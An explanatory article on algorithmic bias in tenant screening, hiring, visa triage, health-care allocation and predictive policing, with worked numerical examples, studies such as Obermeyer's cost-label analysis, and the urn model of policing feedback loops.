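# Algorithmic bias in hiring, housing, visas and policing, and why minority groups are not edge cases

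## How automated decisions work and what "bias" means

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to give skewed or unfair results for some groups of people. It can occur in software that ranks job applicants, risk scores that landlords buy before letting a flat, ratings that border agencies give visa applications, and forecasts used to decide where police patrol. Most of the worry is about protected groups. These are groups of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age, disability or nationality, and the law restricts unequal treatment based on that trait.

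Algorithmic bias is older than modern AI. In the 1980s St George's, a London medical school, used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" by name and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points just for having a non-European name. Women lost three points on average, and the scoring may have denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year.

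### From application to decision

Suppose a nurse applies for a flat, and the landlord orders a report on her from a tenant-screening company. The landlord wants to know whether she will pay the rent. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the company searches the records of past tenants for an event that can stand in for missed rent, such as an eviction filing or a rent debt that a landlord sent to collectors. This event is the label, the recorded outcome that the company trains a model to predict. The label doesn't directly measure whether a tenant paid. An eviction filing, for example, shows only that a landlord went to court, and tenants sometimes win.

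The company then gathers facts about the nurse, which programmers call input features. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed 17 screening companies in its *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022), and all of them offered credit, criminal and eviction records, as standard or for a small extra fee. Some companies also sell income checks, rent-payment histories or social media searches. Several of these features are proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for something else. A credit history stands in for reliability with rent, though it mostly records loans and cards. The CFPB cites estimates that only 1.7 to 2.3 per cent of adult renters have rent payments in their credit files.

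Next, a model turns the features into a score. In a simple statistical model, each feature has a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the scores of past tenants match their labels as closely as possible. Suppose the nurse scores 64, on a scale where 100 is the highest risk. A threshold converts that score into a recommendation, which would be "reject" if the threshold were 60 and "accept" if it were 70. Some companies also offer "accept with conditions". Finally, the landlord either lets her the flat or doesn't.

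The advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 400 Californian landlords for *Screened Out of Housing* (2024). Almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and landlords often relied more on the score than on the underlying records, although in principle they weigh it against everything else in the report. The CFPB knew of no independently validated, public evidence that such scores reliably predict how a tenancy turns out. Advocacy groups also told the US Government Accountability Office, for *Rental Housing* (2025), that a recommendation may arrive without the data or weights behind it, so neither landlord nor renter can find a mistake.

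Employers, border agencies and police forces follow the same steps with different data. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but its files record whom managers hired, so "was hired" becomes the label. The features come from the CV, and the action is an interview or a rejection. A visa office wants to know who will overstay, but it may have only past refusals and recorded breaches to use as labels. Applications with high scores get slower, closer checks, a sorting known as triage. For police, the outcome is crime, and the label is a reported crime or an arrest. The features are often places and times, and the action is a patrol.

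These steps are much the same whatever kind of system produces the score. A visa office can write a table of rules by hand, assigning points for nationality or travel history, so that officials choose the weights that training would otherwise set. An employer can ask a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to predict words, to rate a CV from 1 to 10. No one has to choose a label for that particular job. Associations from the training text take the place of the weights and are harder to inspect, but the model still produces a rating and someone still chooses the cut-off.

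### Counting the errors

Whether the nurse's 64 was a mistake depends on whether she would have paid, which the landlord will never learn if he turns her away. Suppose somebody knew that, of 100 applicants, 20 would fall badly behind with the rent and 80 would pay. The software flags 25 of the 100 as too risky.

| | Would fall behind | Would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
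| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" here means flagged, which is bad news for the applicant. Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 20/100, or 20 per cent.
- The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent.
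- The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, is 5/20, or 25 per cent.
- Precision, the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, is 15/25, or 60 per cent.

An error rate depends on which group it is measured against. The same ten people make up 12.5 per cent of the reliable payers and 40 per cent of the rejected applicants, so a software vendor and a tenants' union can each quote a correct figure and seem to be describing different products. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The software is right about 85 applicants out of 100, but a landlord who accepted everybody would be right about 80. Moving the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because a lower one catches more of the people who will fall behind but also turns away more of the people who would pay.

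In practice, the landlord can't see most of the top row of the table. He finds out about the five bad tenants he accepted, but not the ten good ones he rejected. Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth make the same point about prisoners in a 2020 survey article, which Stoyanovich reprints in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*. The authorities can observe whether someone reoffends only if they release that person.

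### Three meanings of one word

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard. On that definition, a system can be biased by one standard but not by another, and many arguments about algorithms arise because people have different standards in mind.

In statistics, bias means systematic error. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used Patriot missiles to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. A software fault made a Patriot system's predictions of a Scud's position less precise the longer the system had been running, and at least 28 Americans died as a result. The error was systematic, but it was not discrimination because it had nothing to do with membership of any group.

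Other people use "bias" for any difference in results between groups. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) recalls supervising the last alphabetical section of a huge mathematics exam, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames in Z were Asian. The university had sorted the names correctly, and the room had the same lighting and desks as every other room, so this stark difference between groups involved no error and wronged no one. Most differences are harder to interpret. Danks and London note that women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. We can't tell from those percentages alone whether anyone was treated badly.

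The remaining sense of "bias" is wrongful discrimination. St George's is a clear case, but it also involved a difference between groups. In an invented example that separates the two, a landlord owns two identical buildings and scores applicants from two ethnic groups. The groups have equally many applicants, who are equally reliable. He turns away every member of one group from the first building and every member of the other group from the second. His scores are accurate and both groups get the same number of flats, but he has wronged everyone he turned away.

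Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

These standards can conflict. If a protected trait helps predict the outcome but the law forbids its use, a model must either violate the legal standard by using the trait or depart from the statistical standard by leaving it out. Danks and London call this a forced choice between two types of bias. The statement "this system is unbiased" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the standard. A claim that a system is fair must likewise specify which of the rival measures of fairness it uses, such as calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same observed risk in every group.

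Some scholars would rather drop the word "bias". Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports their objection that "algorithmic bias" is too abstract a name for racism or misogyny in software, and that it makes the harm sound like an accident for which nobody is responsible. This objection is stronger against loose use of the term than against writers who specify which standard a system violates and who is responsible.

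### Where bias comes from

Most later work starts from the classification in Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). The paper reserves the word "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others, and both conditions must hold. A random glitch that lowers the credit rating of one applicant with an ethnic surname is unfair to that applicant, but it isn't bias under this definition because it could have happened to anyone. The definition also excludes the Patriot missile fault, one of the paper's own examples, because it was systematic but not unfair.

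From 17 computer systems, in fields from banking to medicine, Friedman and Nissenbaum drew three categories:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and design the system. Their example is loan software that marks down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods because its designers hold stereotypes about who lives there.
- Technical bias comes from constraints and choices in the design. Travel agents in the 1980s used reservation systems owned by American and United Airlines, which ranked flights and showed only two to five per screen. Agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen, so whatever rule set the order decided which airlines got the business.
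- Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances change. A ranking rule that prefers journeys on a single airline may be harmless among domestic carriers. Add foreign carriers, which fly few routes inside the United States, and the same rule pushes them down the list.

The categories are useful for deciding where to look for bias, but they overlap. Stinson tests them on Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to the office that allocates road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so reported more potholes. One could accurately blame prior inequality, the choice of a technology that needs a certain phone, or a mismatch between the users the designers expected and the ones they got.

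### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Many computer scientists would say that the mathematics is neutral and that bias comes from the data, so the remedy is better data. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

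Stinson answers that the dispute depends partly on what "algorithm" means. The word can refer to bare mathematics, which can't be biased, or to a whole hiring system, including its managers and data, which obviously can. In computer science it usually means something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task, and rules that are harmless for one task can be unfair for another. Stinson's example is alphabetical order. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, lost that schooling. Every name in the dataset was correct, so better data could not have helped, but a lottery would at least have spread the delay.

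In a second case, the British government cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of Covid-19, and a statistical model adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, the model could not give one to any of its pupils, however good they were. The training data included every school's results. Stinson blames the way the model tied pupils' grades to their school's past results.

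The argument also works on artificial data, where history can't explain the result. Stinson cites a 2021 demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues with k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters by keeping the total distance to the cluster centres small. For example, a planner may open two clinics on a street where fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 4 and two at kilometre 10. Clinics at 0 and 4 give a total journey of 12 km, all of it travelled by the two people at the far end. If one clinic is at 10, the other must serve the remaining hundred people, who then travel at least 200 km between them. Any procedure that minimises the total will therefore leave the pair far from a clinic. If the objective is instead to minimise the average journey of whichever group travels further, clinics at 2 and 10 do better than the first plan. The pair then travel nothing,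 while the other hundred travel 2 km each instead of nothing. The data are the same in both cases, and only the objective has changed.

Training a model to make as few errors as possible overall also tends to favour larger groups. Chouldechova and Roth point out that if one formula can't fit two groups equally well, it will fit the larger group better, because that group contributes more to the total error. Stinson's *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) finds a related effect in software that recommends films or books based on the choices of similar users. Such software favours items that are already popular.

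A defender of LeCun could reply that the bias is still human because people choose the objective. Stinson would agree that people are responsible, but the repair depends on which part of the system is at fault, not on who is to blame. If a face dataset lacks dark-skinned people, adding them may be enough, as LeCun says, but more data of the same kind won't correct an error caused by the objective or the decision rule.

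Suppose the hundred rental applicants include 90 from a majority group and ten from a minority, with a base rate of 20 per cent in each. Of the 72 majority applicants who would pay, the software wrongly flags six, a false positive rate of 8.3 per cent. Of the eight minority applicants who would pay, it wrongly flags four, a rate of 50 per cent. Every number in the original table stays the same. Luck could explain this gap among eight people, but not among eight thousand. The landlord might treat the four as edge cases, inputs that are rare and outside normal operation, and offer each of them an appeal. Or the company might look for the label, feature, objective or threshold that made their rejection predictable, and change it. The choice depends on whether errors that fall on minorities are exceptions to a working system or a result of how people built it.

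## How past discrimination enters the data

A model learns from the records of earlier decisions, so it can reproduce the prejudice in them even if nobody who builds it is prejudiced. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a widely cited analysis, describes several ways the data can go wrong. The labels may record earlier prejudice, or they may measure something other than what the decision-maker wants to know. The features may reveal a protected trait that the designers meant to leave out. The sample may lack the people whom earlier decision-makers turned away.

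### Labels that record earlier prejudice

The program at St George's docked applicants points for non-European names because it was modelled on the staff's own decisions. Geoffrey Franglen wrote it after studying how his colleagues chose whom to interview, and the school hoped that a computer would make their choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The program had copied the panel's bias without adding to it. *A Racist Episode a Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) reports that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

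Suppose a firm has 100 workers in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, 20 workers have an ability of 50, 20 have 60, and so on up to 90, so both groups average 70. An aptitude test measures ability exactly, but managers have given everyone in group B a mark ten points below their ability. The firm trains a model to predict managers' marks from test score and group, and will interview any applicant whose predicted mark is 75 or more.

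The rule that best fits the records is the test score minus ten for anyone in group B, which matches every past mark exactly. If new applicants have the same mix of ability, the firm interviews 40 of every 100 from group A (those who score 80 or 90) and 20 of every 100 from group B (only those who score 90), even if the prejudiced managers retired years ago.

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on that employer's decisions may learn to mark down applicants from those colleges. Another employer may have rated disabled staff below colleagues who worked equally well, and nothing in its files would show that the ratings were wrong.

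### Features that give away a protected trait

Deleting the group column would fix the problem if the aptitude test were the only other feature. The model would then take five points off everyone, and 40 in every 100 applicants from each group would get an interview.

But a personnel file also shows where a worker lives. Suppose that 90 per cent of group A live in the north of the city and 90 per cent of group B live in the south, whatever their ability. Most southern workers belong to group B, so southerners' marks average nine points below their test scores, while northerners' marks average only one point below. A model that uses test score and district will therefore subtract nine points from southerners' scores and one from northerners' scores.

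| | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Interviews per 100, group A | Interviews per 100, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Model with group column | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Model with district instead | 68.2 | 61.8 | 38 | 22 |

Deleting the column reduced the gap in average scores from ten points to 6.4, and the gap in interviews from 20 to 16. Adding a second feature that divides the groups just as sharply, such as which college people attended, would raise the score gap to 7.8 if college and district were unrelated within each group. Deleting the column also harms two of every 100 applicants from group A, who score 80 but live in the south and now lose their interviews.

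Deleting race from the data doesn't guarantee equal predictions across groups. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) took real mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, simulated which borrowers would default, and trained a model on 2,000 borrowers with about fifty variables each. Removing race left much of the difference in predicted default between white, black and Hispanic applicants. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. The predictions weren't necessarily wrong, because although race had no direct effect on default in the simulation, the groups could still differ in income and other things that did.

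It is also unclear which proxies should be deleted. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but Barocas and Selbst note that other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst found no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected trait to be worrying, or how useful it must be for an employer to use it anyway. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, add that a model without the intuitive proxies will rely on less intuitive ones. With language models, there may be no column to delete. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which such models made racist associations about African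 Americans from dialect alone.

Deleting a protected trait from the data sometimes does harm. A credit score may understate how reliable minority borrowers are because it treats loans from finance companies outside the mainstream less favorably, and minority borrowers use these loans more often. Gillis and Spiess point out that a model given each borrower's race could learn to put less weight on the score for those borrowers. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of "days worked in the past three years" as a measure of job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. A model given data on who had taken leave could allow for it.

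Whether information about the group helps or harms depends on the labels. If the labels are sound but a feature is misleading, the information helps a model correct for that feature. If the labels themselves contain the prejudice, it helps the model reproduce that prejudice, which is how the firm's model came to discriminate. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites research showing that, when labels are biased, removing the right features can improve predictions of the true outcome. The firm could do this by deleting both group and district, but only because it has a perfect aptitude test to use instead.

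### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who need them most. The software in this study used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

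The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They could also see the software's inputs and predictions, which is rare with a commercial product. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored in the top 3 per cent, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

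At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The scores were calibrated for cost, which the software was designed to predict, but not for health. In the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, and the two groups' costs were roughly equal at every other level of risk too.

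Cost was a misleading measure of illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

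To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. Whenever a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation used patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance. So the researchers also trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. In the table, "avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays, and all figures are for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

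| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so which model is "more accurate" depends on what the programme is for.

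Doctors' judgement corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn names at random from the same score bands, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

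This is a historical result about one system, so it doesn't show how health software performs today. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that people with poor access to care often go undiagnosed, so the replacement label, a count of diagnoses, may still miss some of their illness. The same mechanism can occur outside medicine, wherever an institution treats one group differently and then uses its own activity as the label, as when a police force counts arrests in place of crimes.

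### People whom the records leave out

An employer sees how well people work only if it hires them, and a landlord sees whether people pay rent only if it accepts them as tenants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats this as a missing data problem. The data are not missing at random, because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes anyone would see.

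Some missing outcomes exist but nobody recorded them, such as an illness in a patient whom no doctor tested. Others never happened, such as the rejected tenant's rent payments to this landlord, though she may pay another landlord on time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both kinds.

When past discrimination has excluded a group, a model has few examples from which to learn how its members succeed. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm with a few excellent older employees whose credentials differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model trained on the firm's staff will learn to value the credentials of the younger employees and may overlook those of the older ones, even if every performance record is correct.

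Exclusion can also bias a model in favor of the excluded group. Suppose the invented firm's managers hired anyone from group A with an ability of 70 or more but required 80 from group B, and the label is now actual job performance. The workers hired from group A average 80, and those from group B average 85. A model that is given the group but not the test score will rate group B five points higher, although the two groups are identical. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) calls this "bias reversal" and shows that, under its assumptions, a more biased hiring manager produces an algorithm that hires more African Americans.

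The slogan "bias in, bias out" therefore does not always hold. But the reversal depends on accurate outcome data. If the model is trained on the managers' marks, which include the ten-point deduction, the workers hired from group B average 75 and the model favours group A again.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to check whether a system is fair, because a landlord's records don't show how many reliable applicants he rejected from either group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls it naive to compute disparities from accepted people alone. Selection rates are easier to compute because they require only a count of who was accepted.

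Lenders have long used "reject inference" to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Some versions extrapolate from all accepted borrowers, and others give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. Either way, the lender has to assume that rejected people would have behaved like accepted people with similar files. A landlord could avoid that assumption by letting flats to a few randomly chosen flagged applicants, but he would lose some rent.

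### Real differences and faulty records

Defenders of these systems can correctly point out that groups sometimes differ, and that a model isn't biased merely because its predictions differ too. But a model can also be biased because it understates a real difference. In the health study, Black patients were less healthy on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions each compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the cost label hid much of that difference.

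A good way to check the records in each case is to compare them with a second measure of the same thing. In the invented firm, a group A worker with a mark of 70 has an ability of 70, but a group B worker with that mark has an ability of 80. If the firm counted completed repairs, it would see group B outperform group A at every mark. If the groups did equally well at each mark, it would have much less reason to suspect the managers. Obermeyer and colleagues made this sort of check when they compared the scores with blood tests. The second measure has to come from a different source, because a manager's marks will agree with the bonuses that the same manager hands out.

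Another approach is to change only the protected trait and see whether the decision changes. In 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, came across an administrator using the admissions program and asked him to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian. The applicant scored 19, which was good enough for an interview. Entered as female and non-Caucasian, the same applicant scored 37, which meant rejection. A difference in merit could not explain the change. *A Blot on the Profession* argues that foreign names could not be defended as a sign of poor English either, because everyone who applied on the standard British form would have had a good command of the language.

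No one could have run Collier's test on the selection panel. Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can reproduce an algorithm's outputs and measure its biases under controlled conditions. They are right about programs like the one at St George's, but the test would have found nothing in the health software, which did not use race, or in the firm's model after district had replaced group. To find the bias in those systems, investigators would have had to question the label each was trained to predict.

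A high accuracy score doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because it measures agreement with the disputed labels. The firm's biased model predicts past marks without any error. A model that reported everyone's true ability would differ from those marks by ten points for every worker in group B, so the biased model would score higher on an accuracy test. Barocas and Selbst write that when the data are biased, "standard tests of validity will report good performance".

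Measures of fairness can fail for the same reason. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations with faulty labels, in which enforcing any fairness measure that used those labels failed. Enforcing selection-rate parity, which doesn't use them, fully removed the disparities only when the error was a uniform shift, like the managers' ten points.

American employment law also gives accuracy considerable weight. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a neutral practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Barocas and Selbst conclude that accurate prediction will often be enough, even when the correlations behind it reflect past prejudice. An applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as a corrected model, but must first work out what is wrong with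 the existing one. Applicants can also expect less federal help than when Barocas and Selbst were writing. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The hardest case is when the records are accurate but discrimination still produced them. Barocas and Selbst observe that people who work among hostile colleagues may actually perform worse. An honest assessor will record this, a second measure would show the same gap, and a better model would only predict it more precisely. Barocas and Selbst suggest that the employer change the workplace, for instance by offering more training or hours that suit parents, after which the old predictions may no longer hold.

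## Predictive policing and feedback loops

Police use crime forecasts to decide which streets to patrol, and whatever officers find there goes into the data for the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data on which it is later trained or updated. Police records therefore change as the system is used, whereas an employer's old personnel files stay the same while a hiring model learns from them. A feedback loop can preserve an old bias or turn a small difference between two neighbourhoods into a large one.

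### Forecasts of places and scores for people

The best-known system for predicting where crime will happen is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and lists the highest-risk boxes for officers before each shift. The method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each box has a constant background rate of crime, and every recorded crime adds risk that fades over time, as the risk of aftershocks does. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It has no data on race, but a box on a map can be a proxy for race, as a district was in the invented firm.

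Other systems score people. From 2012 Chicago's police kept a list that scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, to warn him against committing further crimes. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an evidence review from the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that an early version of the list did not reduce gun violence. People on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit by paying four residents $105,000, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and ended the programme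 for good.

A person harmed by a flawed individual risk score can sue, as the Pasco residents did. Flawed crime maps are harder to challenge because they spread extra stops over everyone in a neighbourhood, and no resident can easily prove that a forecast brought the police to the street.

### What police records leave out

Police learn of a crime when somebody reports it or when an officer comes across it. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80 per cent of reports, and police on the scene for about 6 per cent. These shares vary by offence. Someone whose car is stolen will phone the police, but neither party to a drug deal will, so records of drug crime mostly show where officers were looking.

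*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, tested this in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys also measure it. They combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real make-up, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

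Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This run had no feedback loop, and the algorithm was only reproducing the pattern in the records. To add a loop, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back in. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

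No police force acted on these forecasts, and the 20 per cent is an assumption. The estimates also assume that people commit drug offences where they live. Lum defends this second assumption in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. About 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, she writes, and most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Some users do travel, but travel alone is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

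### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine one officer who covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the matching district. Patrols are therefore proportional to recorded crime.
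2. The officer finds a crime with a fixed probability, which is the district's true crime rate.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either district. Patrols should then be split evenly, but the urn model does not tend towards an even split. If 60 of the 90 crimes on record are in A, the officer spends about two-thirds of the days there and makes about two-thirds of new discoveries there. The record stays close to two to one, and the new discoveries appear to confirm it.

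When the starting record is short, chance determines how patrols are eventually divided. Each district's long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

If the crime rate in B is 11 per cent, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. When patrols are split evenly, 52.4 per cent of new discoveries come from B. But once the officer spends 52.4 per cent of the days there, B supplies 54.8 per cent of new discoveries. At every split, B's share of the new records is larger than its share of the old ones, so its share of all records keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share tends to 100 per cent.

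The proof is about the very long run. If each district starts with fifty recorded crimes, and luck plays no part, an officer making one visit a day would take roughly 300,000 years to bring B's share to 75 per cent. Between nearly equal districts, the old records matter far more than the one-point difference in crime. The drift is much faster if the difference is larger and the software discards old data, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using Lum and Isaac's figures for two Oakland districts. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one and seven in the other, although estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first. That district should have received 61 per cent of the patrols, but its share converged on 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

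Real systems also use crimes that residents report, and those reports come in no matter where the officer is sent. The table applies the formula of Ensign and colleagues to three pairs of districts, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate and that reported crimes count the same as crimes the officer discovers.

| Crime rate in A and B | Correct share of patrols for B | Long-run share, discoveries only | Long-run share, discoveries and reports |
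|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | Anything, depending on old records and luck | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

Reports remove most of the error. The remaining error is largest when the districts really differ, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of the crimes officers discover. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A and the rest in B, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. Over 100 days, it keeps a tenth of the discoveries from 90 days in A and nine-tenths of those from ten days in B. Each area contributes nine days' worth, so any difference in the new records reflects a difference in crime. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to pick. Crimes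 reported by residents don't need this correction. A police force could apply it to PredPol without knowing how the software works internally, and in simulations PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around the correct split.

The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and every district has some chance of a visit. If officers search people more aggressively in A, the extra finds will still inflate A's estimated crime rate. PredPol sends officers to the boxes with the highest predicted risk, and no weighting can recover crimes from a box that nobody patrols. The model also leaves out deterrence.

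### Do victims' reports avoid the loop?

In response to the Oakland study, PredPol's makers pointed out that their software uses neither arrests nor drug offences and relies on crimes such as burglary, which victims report. This reply is correct in the urn model, where using only reports removes the feedback loop because the officer's movements no longer affect the data. Lum answers that reporting also varies from place to place, so the forecasts can still be biased.

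*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) measured how much this could matter, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of crime victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others. The researchers simulated six years of crime at the surveyed rates, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. The model then picked 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

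The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city and the lowest rate of reporting. The model placed only 20 per cent of the correct number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, it placed 126 per cent of the correct number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent reported, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a square in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot.

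The simulated patrols had no effect on the data, so none of this involved a feedback loop. The errors were also hard to correct. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but often put them in the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show where the unreported crimes were. A full correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

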